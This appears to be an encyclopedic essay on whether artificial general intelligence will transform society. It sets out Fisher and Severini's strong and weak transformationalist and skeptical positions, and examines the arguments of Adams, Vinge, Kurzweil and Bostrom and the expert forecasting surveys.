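# Transformationalists and Skeptics: The Debate over Whether Artificial General Intelligence Will Transform Society

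## The question and the two camps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can match or surpass human ability across a wide range of tasks. Some of the largest technology companies are trying to build it, and scientists, investors, economists and philosophers have long argued about what would happen if they succeeded. Most of the public argument is about whether AGI would be good or bad for humanity, but a prior question is whether AI will profoundly change society at all. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) call people who expect such a change transformationalists and people who doubt it skeptics. People in either camp may think AI is dangerous or harmless.

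### Whether AI will transform society, and whether that would be good

A 2023 episode shows how easily debate over whether AGI will be good or bad can obscure the earlier question of whether it will transform society. On 30 May, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, also known as the AI Extinction Statement, signed by AI researchers and public figures. It calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signatories who worked in AI at more than 350. They included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited researchers in computer science, who had left Google that month, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

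Thirteen days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the warning. In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (2023), he said that the scientists who developed the technology had declared it an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and added: "We must take those warnings seriously." This went further than the signatories had. Someone who gives AI a one in fifty chance of ending humanity, and thinks a fairly ordinary future much likelier, could have signed the warning in good conscience. One signatory was the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whose work Fisher and Severini cite in their account of the skeptics on the deep uncertainty of long-range estimates. Some experts did not sign. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, had not, and The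 Decoder's *Existential risk* noted the absence of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had himself called for more regulation of AI.

Fisher and Severini open their paper with this exchange. They object that Guterres presented the warning as the uniform assessment of experts, when experts disagree about whether the world is heading toward a transformative AGI at all. They slightly overstate the link between the statement and his proposals on AI governance, which they describe as a direct response to it. Guterres named neither the statement nor its organisers, was introducing a policy brief on disinformation, and turned within a few sentences to the hate and lies already circulating on digital platforms. But he did leave out the disagreement among experts, and he left it out again when he addressed the Security Council that July. In that speech he contrasted the more than fifty years that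 printed books took to spread across Europe with the two months in which the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users. The number of users measures how fast people take up a product, which is compatible with almost any view of how much the product will change their lives.

Optimists and pessimists about AI often agree that it will transform society, but disagree about whether the change will be good. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes this difference to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses the pessimists as naive or self-interested, but the title of his 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, also implies a transformation. Sam Altman of OpenAI fits both groups. He signed the statement about extinction two years after predicting a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable".

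People who doubt AGI can also be critics of the AI industry, as Sloane (2026) is. In *"Predicted" Author Mona Sloane on AI's Vision for Society*, she describes AGI as "allegedly inevitable, but always-in-the-future", and welcomes the shift of public worry to how data centres affect electricity bills, noise and the value of nearby homes.

### What "transform" could mean

AGI refers to what a machine can do and transformation to what happens to a society, and either could in principle come without the other. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) criticise the term AGI because they find it poorly defined and think it directs attention to humanlike machines when less general systems could have very large effects. They prefer "transformative AI", although earlier writers had used that phrase in quite different ways. The grant-maker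 Holden Karnofsky used it in 2016 to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The political scientist Michael Horowitz set a far lower bar in 2018, applying it to anything that goes beyond a narrow task and falls short of superintelligence.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone start from the claim that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, even one with the will, knowledge and resources to try. Getting rid of electricity now, for example, would probably kill a great many people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. They then divide irreversible changes into three levels by breadth (how many parts of life they affect) and extremity (how large they are for their time).

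AI is *narrowly transformative* if it could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. Nuclear weapons are the historical example, since they permanently changed how great powers thought about war but left most of daily life unchanged. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that the AI available when they wrote could already have this kind of effect if governments used it widely enough for surveillance.

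*Transformative AI*, used without a qualifier, means AI that could change most important aspects of life and society. A rise in productivity across the economy would be one sign of such a change. Electricity and the internal combustion engine are examples of technologies with this kind of effect. Economists call them general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement, end up in wide and varied use, and have many spillover effects on other activities.

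*Radically transformative AI* meets that standard and is also extreme enough to change the long-run trends in human progress and well-being, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years, and both curves steepen sharply at the industrial revolution. They hold that no single technological change has had so broad an impact on such measures. They can name no single invention as a precedent for this level because past changes of this size seem to have come from clusters of technologies, though AI may itself be closer to a cluster than to one invention.

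All three levels describe potential and are not predictions, but the claim that AI will transform society is modest at the lowest level and extraordinary at the highest. Fisher and Severini do not say which level they mean. Their leading transformationalists expect a singularity, a hypothesised point at which technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before. This would be at or beyond the top of the scale. Much of the skeptical economics they discuss concerns productivity, the marker of the middle level. The same person could therefore be a transformationalist by one standard and a skeptic by the other.

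### Different words for similar expectations

In April 2025, the Knight First Amendment Institute published an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called *AI as Normal Technology*. The title sounds like a denial that AI will transform anything, but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. Their "normal" is roughly what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call transformative. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of their view, it is also normal for a new technology to create bubbles and monopolies, displace some jobs, and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. The label has misled people. One participant in a forum discussion, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objected that the phrase brings to mind smartphones and autocorrect.

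*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, represented the opposite view in 2025. They expect AI to transform the world radically within about a decade, mainly because AI systems will take over AI research. In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. A joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November. Both groups thought that AI would be at least as big a deal as the internet. They thought it possible that AI systems would outscore human experts on the main benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, by 2027 or 2028, but neither group would have been much surprised if such systems still could not reliably book a flight to Paris in 2029.

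They also agreed that if people developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years, the result would not be normal at all. By "strong AGI" they meant systems that can do virtually everything humans can do, just as well but faster and cheaper.

The two groups still disagreed about what would happen, and their forecasts cannot both come true, whatever the outcome is called. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively as their median dates for strong AGI, meaning that each thought it as likely as not to arrive by then. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that, for at least fifty years, people would outperform the best AI in many jobs.

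Different thresholds, like different labels, can make people appear to disagree. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, defined transformative AI as AI that replaces humans for at least half of all economically useful work, and noted that researchers had reached no consensus on the threshold. In the summer of 2018, they asked people at three AI conferences when AI would be able to do various shares of the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent gave even odds that AI would be able to do half of those tasks within ten years, and 99 per cent of them within fifty. A respondent with these views could forecast a transformation for 2028 or for 2068, depending on which share they counted as transformative.

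Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe a 2016 survey in which experts gave a median estimate of 45 years until high-level machine intelligence, but 120 years until AI would outperform humans at all jobs. They consider the two questions logically equivalent. Since a change of wording can move the answer by 75 years, it is risky to place people in camps based on a single question.

### Fisher and Severini's four positions

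Mark Fisher is an assistant professor in the Department of Government at Georgetown University, and John Severini is a doctoral student there. Their manuscript is dated January 2025, so they had finished writing before *AI 2027* and the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor came out that April. They took their examples from older literature, from the early theorists of the singularity to the economics of 2024. They posted the manuscript online on 21 August 2025, and it also appeared in *Oxford Intersections: AI in Society*.

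They work with what they call "stylized contrasts". That is, they simplify the positions in order to bring out the assumptions behind them, and they do not claim that real people fall neatly into place. The skeptics in particular are, on their account, less an organised camp than a running reaction to transformationalist arguments. Fisher and Severini divide each camp into a strong and a weak variant:

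| Position | What its holders believe |
|---|---|
| Strong transformationalism | AI will inevitably transform society. |
| Weak transformationalism | The transformation is probable, but nobody can guarantee it. |
| Weak skepticism | Forecasters can predict long-run technological change, and it will be slower or smaller than transformationalists say. |
| Strong skepticism | Nobody can make such forecasts, or they do not deserve priority, or machine intelligence is impossible. |

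Their main example of strong transformationalism is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and their main example of weak transformationalism is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Theodore Modis, who fits growth curves to historical data, represents weak skepticism. For strong skepticism they name Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI who distrusts long-range prediction, and John Searle, a philosopher of mind who argued against the possibility of non-biological intelligence.

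In the paper's abstract, transformationalists in general argue that AI's effect will come "inevitably", which blurs the scheme somewhat because the word fits only the strong variant. The difference between the strong and weak variants also depends, in the abstract, on tolerance for epistemic risk, which is the risk of inaccuracy that a person takes on by believing something with a given confidence. Fisher and Severini don't define the term.

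Three questions divide the camps, in their analysis, and anyone with a view on the future of AI has to answer all three, if only by assumption:

- Can intelligence be non-biological, and could people tell if they had built it?
- How far ahead can anyone forecast technology?
- Will technological progress accelerate, hold steady or stagnate?

For the last question, Fisher and Severini offer a simple model that compares *B*, the growth of bottlenecks to further progress, with *I*, the growth of innovations that overcome them. If *B* > *I*, each advance takes more time and effort than the last, and progress stagnates. If *B* = *I*, new ideas keep pace with new obstacles, and progress stays roughly proportional. If *B* < *I*, each innovation makes later ones easier, and the gains compound toward a singularity. The three worlds are ideal types, and a society could move from one to another.

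Fisher and Severini therefore argue that the dispute depends more on beliefs about history and technological change than on facts about the machines. They grant that many debates about AI are highly technical, such as whether current methods can keep scaling up. But AGI was still hypothetical when they wrote, and they follow Bostrom in holding that detailed knowledge of today's systems cannot settle what a future one will be like, so experts fall back on metaphors and assumptions about the course of history, where their technical training gives them no special authority. Fisher and Severini conclude that governments consulting computer scientists about the future of AI should also consult political theorists and philosophers of history, science and technology.

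Some of what the rival camps have written since fits the thesis well. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition, and they are guided by the slow spread of earlier technologies. On the other side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic".

The explanation that follows that word fits less well, however. The AI Futures Project describes the disagreement as being over whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, which is a prediction that events can confirm or refute. Fisher and Severini write that answers to their three questions cannot be scientifically proven, yet they use economists' measurements of research productivity to address the third. Their first question, whether machines can really think, may also matter less than they suppose.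 If, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue, AI could transform society without humanlike intelligence, the forecast does not depend on the answer. In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two groups wrote that they were working together on metrics to show early on which of their two futures is arriving. Such metrics would be pointless if the groups differed only in their philosophy of history.

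## Strong transformationalism: transformation is inevitable

Strong transformationalists are certain that AI will transform society, and they base this more on a supposed law of technological progress than on any particular AI system. Fisher and Severini trace the position to the Singularitarians, who became a self-conscious movement in the 1980s and 1990s and expected technology to accelerate toward a singularity. The idea of such a law is older than the electronic computer, and some of its first proponents were less sure of it than their successors.

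### Early laws of acceleration

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams used coal to measure the progress of society. He roughly estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He compared this with the growth in the power of ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could pay a small sum to cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. He had no comparable figures for the eighteenth century, so he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five. He concluded that the law of acceleration was "definite and constant as any law of mechanics" and that the acceleration would not slow to suit human convenience.

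Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, Adams tried to give the law a mathematical form. He supposed that human thought passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years would lead to a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, which he dated from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, and then an "Ethereal" Phase of about four, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921.

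Fisher and Severini credit Adams with predicting near-infinite progress by or before 2025. That year comes from a variant of his calculation in which the Mechanical Phase lasts until 2000 and the later phases last about 20 years and four and a half years, so the series ends around 2025. Adams thought the change negligible because the last phase would be equally short either way, but it moved the end date by more than a century. The date therefore depends on a judgement about when a period of intellectual history closed, which coal statistics could not settle.

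Adams also left the outcome open, writing that people might eventually gain control of cosmic forces or that there might be "an indefinitely long stationary period". In the earlier essay, he had remarked that if the mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the century's leading mathematicians. Ulam recalled talking with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" after which life as people knew it could not go on. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for example by becoming infinite. The remark is a paraphrase, describes only an appearance, and gives neither a date nor a cause, though later writers have treated it as a founding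 prediction. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann had foreseen the events leading to the Second World War with amazing accuracy, but had then wrongly thought a further calamity extremely likely and almost immediate.

### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism that connects accelerating progress to intelligent machines, which neither Adams nor von Neumann, as far as Ulam reports him, was talking about. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

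Good thought that this would "unquestionably" happen once an ultraintelligent machine existed, but he was more cautious about whether anyone would build one. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes his estimate that it was "more probable than not" that one would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge was a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Fisher and Severini credit him with the first published claim, in 1983, that the singularity was inevitable. At that time he held that the technical process behind it could not yet be predicted and was not important. By 1993, in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, he had more to offer on both points. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence:

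- computers that "wake up";
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- connections between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge saw the several routes to superhuman intelligence as another reason to be confident that it would arrive. The first three depended on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

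Vinge also allowed that "maybe it won't happen at all." He described a 1992 workshop at which participants had argued about the computing power of the brain. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Others suspected that single neurons did far more than most people believed, in which case, Vinge calculated, computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If that was true, or if philosophers such as Searle were right that machines could not think, he expected hardware progress to level off soon after 2000, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

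This concession creates a problem for his main argument. Vinge relied on the hardware trend to show that intelligent machines were coming, but he also thought the trend would stop unless machines could take over more of the design work. Extending the trend to the point of machine intelligence therefore assumes part of what he used it to show.

Vinge's claim of inevitability was conditional: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that competition would drive people to bring it about even if every government feared the result. He thought people could still influence how it began.

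### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil makes the most ambitious case for inevitability. He accepts an obvious objection to extending any technological trend, that every technology runs out of room for improvement. Its progress follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. According to his law, when one technology approaches its ceiling, engineers move to another and use the tools and knowledge from the first to develop it.

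Suppose each new kind of computer hardware makes computing a hundred times cheaper over twenty years and then stops improving. The first kind raises the amount of computing that a dollar buys from 1 to 100, the second from 100 to 10,000, and the third from 10,000 to a million. Each technology levels off, but across the whole sequence the amount of computing that a dollar buys doubles about every three years on average. Kurzweil calls this pattern a "cascade of S-curves".

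Kurzweil then adds a second kind of feedback. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on improving it, so the rate of growth rises. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* sets out the mathematics. In the simplest version, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, so knowledge grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the knowledge that already exists. Kurzweil's fuller version multiplies this growth by exponentially growing computing resources. Knowledge then follows a double exponential, in which the exponent also grows exponentially.

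Sandberg points out that the model gives no clear reason for the computing resources to keep to their own steady exponential. More knowledge would presumably make society richer and allow it to build more computers. If so, the equations no longer give a double exponential, but reach infinity at a finite date. The difference can be seen in a general growth equation:

*X*′ = *gX*<sup>φ</sup>

Here *X* is the stock of knowledge, *X*′ is the speed at which it grows, and *g* is a positive constant. If φ equals 1, growth is exponential. If φ is even slightly above 1, *X* becomes infinite in a finite time, and if φ is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. Small differences in φ, which is very hard to measure, therefore lead to very different forecasts. Kurzweil told colleagues that he found an exponent above 1 difficult to justify in theory, and he tentatively ruled out faster-than-exponential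 growth because he thought infinite information unlikely.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can see very little, rather than to a point of infinite growth. Although technological growth follows a smooth curve, its effects on society are uneven. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later, the network was growing at the same rate, from 10 million nodes to 20 million, and was changing the world.

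Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil extends the law far beyond technology, to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, the origin of life, brains capable of abstract thought, and human tools. He sees all of these as a single process that creates patterns of increasing order. He places the singularity, the merging of human and artificial intelligence, in the mid-2040s, and expects intelligence eventually to spread from Earth and fill the universe.

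Kurzweil's forecast about machines depends on more ordinary estimates of hardware and software. In his 2006 response, he estimated that a computer would need 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second to reproduce the functions of all regions of the human brain. He used the higher figure to be conservative, and expected the computers of the 2040s to be billions of times more powerful than that. For the software, he predicted that within about twenty years scientists would work out the principles by which the brain's several hundred regions operate. He thought this was manageable because the human genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes.

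Those twenty years ended in 2026, and neuroscientists have not come close to such an account of the brain, which was supposed to prove that the software would exist. This does not refute Kurzweil's forecast of machine intelligence, since he said that the brain was not the only source of intelligent algorithms, and developers have made great progress by other means.

### The argument in four premises

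Vinge and Kurzweil differ on many details, but the case for inevitability can be put as four premises:

1. **The trend is real.** Technology as a whole has been accelerating for a long time. This requires some way of comparing coal, printing and microchips on a single scale, and a result that does not depend on which inventions someone chooses to count.
2. **The trend will continue.** Each time a technology reaches its ceiling, people must find a successor soon enough to keep up the pace, at least until machines can do the work of invention themselves.
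3. **The trend leads to superhuman intelligence.** Machine intelligence must be possible, and whatever is growing must be what it requires. Cheaper computing, for example, helps only if someone also finds the right software.
4. **Nothing can stop it.** No war, shortage, law or common decision can halt the process for good.

Transformation is inevitable only if all four assumptions are certain. Someone who gave each a 90 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give transformation only about a 66 per cent chance. That is more than enough reason to prepare for it, but it is a weak transformationalist position. Fisher and Severini likewise argue that the strongest version requires absolute confidence in every assumption.

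Vinge could reply that if one route to superhuman intelligence fails, another may succeed. This is a good reason to raise the probability of the third premise, but by less than it might seem, because three of his four routes need continued progress in hardware and would all suffer if it stopped.

There is also a gap between the second premise and the third. Sandberg finds nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, and Vinge's own paper uses more than one of them. The most common are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another. Sandberg thinks historical data on the pace of change can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would start with a new kind of machine and need not continue any older trend. Good's argument could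 be sound even if Adams and Kurzweil were wrong about history, and their being right would not necessarily make his machine more likely.

### From "has continued" to "must continue"

The smooth curves make the first premise look easier to establish than it is. Modis collected turning points in evolution and human history. Kurzweil plotted them and concluded that the rate of major shifts was doubling every decade, while Modis fitted a single S-curve to the same data, with the present about halfway along it. Sandberg warns that such lists favour recent events, which people remember better and find more dramatic, and that a writer who expects a singularity can easily choose points that lead to one. In an extreme case, one author used five data points to date the limit of human "mindsteps" to 2053.

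Better data do not necessarily show steady acceleration either. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg reviews, studied estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few periods of roughly constant growth rates fit the estimates well, and better than a single curve rising toward infinity. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era, every 909 years in the farming era, and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Hanson thinks another jump may come this century. But a series of rare jumps supports a law of acceleration much less than a smooth curve would, because growth within one era does not guarantee that another era will follow.

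A real trend can end. Several researchers fitted the growth of world population to a hyperbola, a curve on which population would become infinite at a definite date. The curve fit a long stretch of history well, and there was a plausible explanation: more people produced more inventions, which allowed the world to support more people. But after 1970, population growth stopped following the curve. The close fit to past data did not show that the conditions behind the growth would last.

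Kurzweil knows this danger. When the writer Kevin Kelly discussed an extension of one of Kurzweil's charts, which plots major shifts in biological and technological evolution on a logarithmic time axis, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He said the chart showed only that acceleration had occurred. In his view, a straight line on a graph of exponential growth can be extended if the time axis is linear, but only after checking that the technologies needed to support it "are available and will not saturate".

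This is a sensible rule, and it undermines the claim of inevitability. Kurzweil says that his book discusses at length the technologies that will keep hardware and software improving. If his evidence is good, it justifies a forecast for as long as those technologies last. After that, he can rely only on the law, which summarizes past cases in which a successor technology appeared and cannot guarantee that another will.

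Sandberg notes that even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light could reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth in the use of physical resources must eventually end. But strong transformationalism requires the trend to hold only until AI is capable enough to transform society. This makes the second premise much more believable, though still not certain. The question is then whether growth in particular technologies will continue over particular decades.

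### Inevitability without the cosmos

Fisher and Severini cite technology executive Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* as a recent example of strong transformationalism. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Fisher and Severini explain Altman's phrase as shorthand for the belief that technological progress in general "follows an exponential curve".

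The fall in chip prices does not by itself show that everything else will become cheaper, because houses and medical care depend on land, materials and people's time, which do not become cheaper just because transistors do. AI might lower these other prices by doing work that people now do. But that fall in prices would then be a result of AI's success, so it could not also be evidence that AI will succeed.

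Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was running Microsoft AI when Fisher and Severini wrote, develops the view at greater length in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He distances himself from the Singularitarians, but Fisher and Severini argue that he repeats their reasoning that the growth of computer hardware is part of a wider exponential pattern, that this pattern will continue, and that the result will be almost impossible to control. They complain that he avoids giving the universe a purpose only by turning technology into "a Promethean monolith living out its own inevitable fate", which, on this reading, is a metaphor used in place of an explanation.

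The charge is only partly fair. Fisher and Severini themselves report that Suleyman sometimes treats exponential growth as a property of technology itself, but elsewhere explains it by demand, the cost of production, and the incentives of inventors and chief executives. The second explanation is not mystical. A sentence about what technology does may be shorthand for the choices of millions of people, as it is when economists say that prices rise.

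If that is what Suleyman means, however, it is harder for him to claim that the transformation is inevitable, because demand can fall, costs can rise, and governments can change incentives. These causes may make the transformation very likely, but they do not put it beyond human choice. If technology grew exponentially by its own nature, the transformation would be beyond human choice, but that claim does not explain why the growth happens.

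### The charge of religious reasoning

Some critics think strong transformationalism has more in common with religion than with science. Fisher and Severini cite a 2012 paper by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (fideism is reliance on faith instead of reason). Fisher and Severini also list the philosopher John Gray, who wrote a 2011 essay on the subject, *On the Road to Immortality*, and the writer Meghan O'Gieblyn, who finds strong similarities, and a possible historical link, between the Singularitarians and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

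Kurzweil's language resembles that of religion. He has called the singularity humanity's "destiny" and the spread of order the "purpose" of technological change. This reasoning is teleological, meaning that it explains events by the end toward which they lead. Other transformationalists have also come close to theology. An anonymous thought experiment, "Roko's Basilisk", imagines an otherwise benign superintelligence that punishes people who did not help to create it. Readers have compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that the stakes make it prudent to believe in God.

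When a documentary interviewer asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." Fisher and Severini call him coy about God. The joke fits his belief that intelligence will one day fill the universe, but it is not a reply to his critics.

A prediction can resemble a religious belief and still be true. People have hoped for longer lives and feared the end of the world for religious reasons, but medicine has lengthened lives and nuclear weapons could kill a great many people. The comparison with religion weakens an argument only if the argument relies on faith. Kurzweil's estimates of computing power and brain complexity require no cosmic purpose, and anyone can check them against events. He needs such a purpose to conclude from these estimates that the singularity is destined, because only a universe that tends toward greater intelligence could guarantee that people will overcome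 every future obstacle in time. He has no independent evidence for this tendency. Without it, his case still gives reasons to expect a transformation but does not show that one is inevitable.

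## Weak transformationalism: transformation is probable

Weak transformationalists expect AI to transform society but allow that it may not. They do not have to show that transformation is inevitable, because a forecast can be worth acting on at 60 or 70 per cent, but they do have to justify the probability they give. Nick Bostrom, former head of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has tried to support such a forecast with a two-condition argument and a survey of experts.

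### Bostrom's two conditions

In "The Future of Humanity" (2009), Bostrom considered how humanity might reach "posthumanity", a state far beyond present human limits. Fisher and Severini report two conditions that he thought must hold. Technology must continue to develop on its current course indefinitely, and superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain, must be technically feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely, but that nobody could guarantee either in advance.

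If the two conditions are enough to bring about a transformation, its probability is:

*P*(transformation) = *P*(development continues) × *P*(superintelligence is feasible, given that development continues)

Someone who gives each condition an 80 per cent chance should give transformation a 64 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, the chance falls to 49 per cent, so a person can think both conditions likely but transformation slightly less likely than not. If the two probabilities are equal, each must be above about 71 per cent for transformation to be probable. The 64 and 49 per cent figures are upper limits if the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. To make them sufficient, Bostrom must also assume that people who keep developing technology will eventually build whatever can be built, and that the result will change society.

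The condition that development continues covers three of the four premises behind strong transformationalism, all except the one about superhuman intelligence. Bostrom's version depends on no fewer uncertain premises, but it is more modest because he acknowledges the uncertainty.

Neither condition includes a date, so a person could accept the argument and expect superintelligence in 2040 or in 3040. Suppose someone thinks there is a 72 per cent chance that it ever arrives and, if it does, even odds that it arrives by 2050. This person puts the chance of arrival by 2050 at 36 per cent, and so believes that transformation is probable, but probably not in the next few decades. Anyone who wants governments to act soon therefore also needs evidence about timing.

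### Surveys in place of trends

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and based his timeline on surveys of experts. He concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century, perhaps much sooner, and that superintelligence might follow soon after.

He had helped run one of these surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people from four groups in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", which people associate with particular groups and opinions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability of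 HLMI, or ticked "never". They then estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty.

| Group | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% |
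| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% |

Across all groups, the median year for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI was 2022, and for a 90 per cent chance 2075. These medians exclude respondents who ticked "never", as 4 per cent did for the 50 per cent question and 16.5 per cent for the 90 per cent question. Some answers are hard to reconcile. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8 per cent ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim", but only 1.2 per cent said the chance of HLMI would never reach even 10 per cent.

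Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This is close to Bostrom's condition that technological development continues, so respondents did not estimate how likely that condition is to hold. Someone who accepts a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2040 under this assumption, but sees a 15 per cent chance of a disruption that would prevent it, should lower the probability to about 43 per cent.

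The groups differed more about superintelligence than about HLMI. The most cited authors' median estimates were a 50 per cent chance of HLMI by 2050 and a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that, which together imply at least a 25 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2080. The AGI conference participants' median estimates imply at least a 45 per cent chance by 2070. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think superintelligence is "likely to come in a few decades", which fits the AGI participants' estimates better than those of the most cited authors.

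### Who answered, and what they already believed

People who think AGI is a confused idea are unlikely to answer a poll about when it will arrive. Fisher and Severini consider this selection bias almost certain and impossible to measure. They add that the response rate was low and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the poll's creators.

They also question where the experts got their beliefs. They argue that singularitarian thinking was pervasive among AI researchers at the time and possibly over-represented in the sample, so the answers probably drew on the same assumptions about accelerating progress that Bostrom claimed to have left behind. By reporting the answers as data, he hid those assumptions and gave them "an air of scientific credibility". If this is right, weak transformationalism rests on the same assumptions as strong transformationalism and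 differs only in assigning a probability to the outcome.

Müller and Bostrom knew about the selection problem. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote speech at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". They randomly picked 28 non-respondents from that conference and from the group of most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three people did. The two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the conference participant expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but three people are too few to show much.

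The AGI participants had the highest response rate and gave the earliest dates. Because they made up 42 per cent of the sample, they pulled the overall median down to 2040. The medians of the other three groups all lie between 2048 and 2050, so the overall median would have been in that range without the AGI participants. Over-representation of AGI enthusiasts therefore moved the median eight to ten years earlier. This is a real distortion, but the forecast without them is still mid-century. The results by group do not show how people who shared Dreyfus's opinion would have answered.

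Later work found the same pattern. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the conference people attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. People at the Human-Level AI conference, which included the annual AGI conference, gave earlier dates with less uncertainty than people at two general AI conferences. They were also more likely to complete the survey (51 per cent against 38 per cent). Selection can matter even more in questions about risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, an audience at Harvard University gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the wording also differed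 slightly and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

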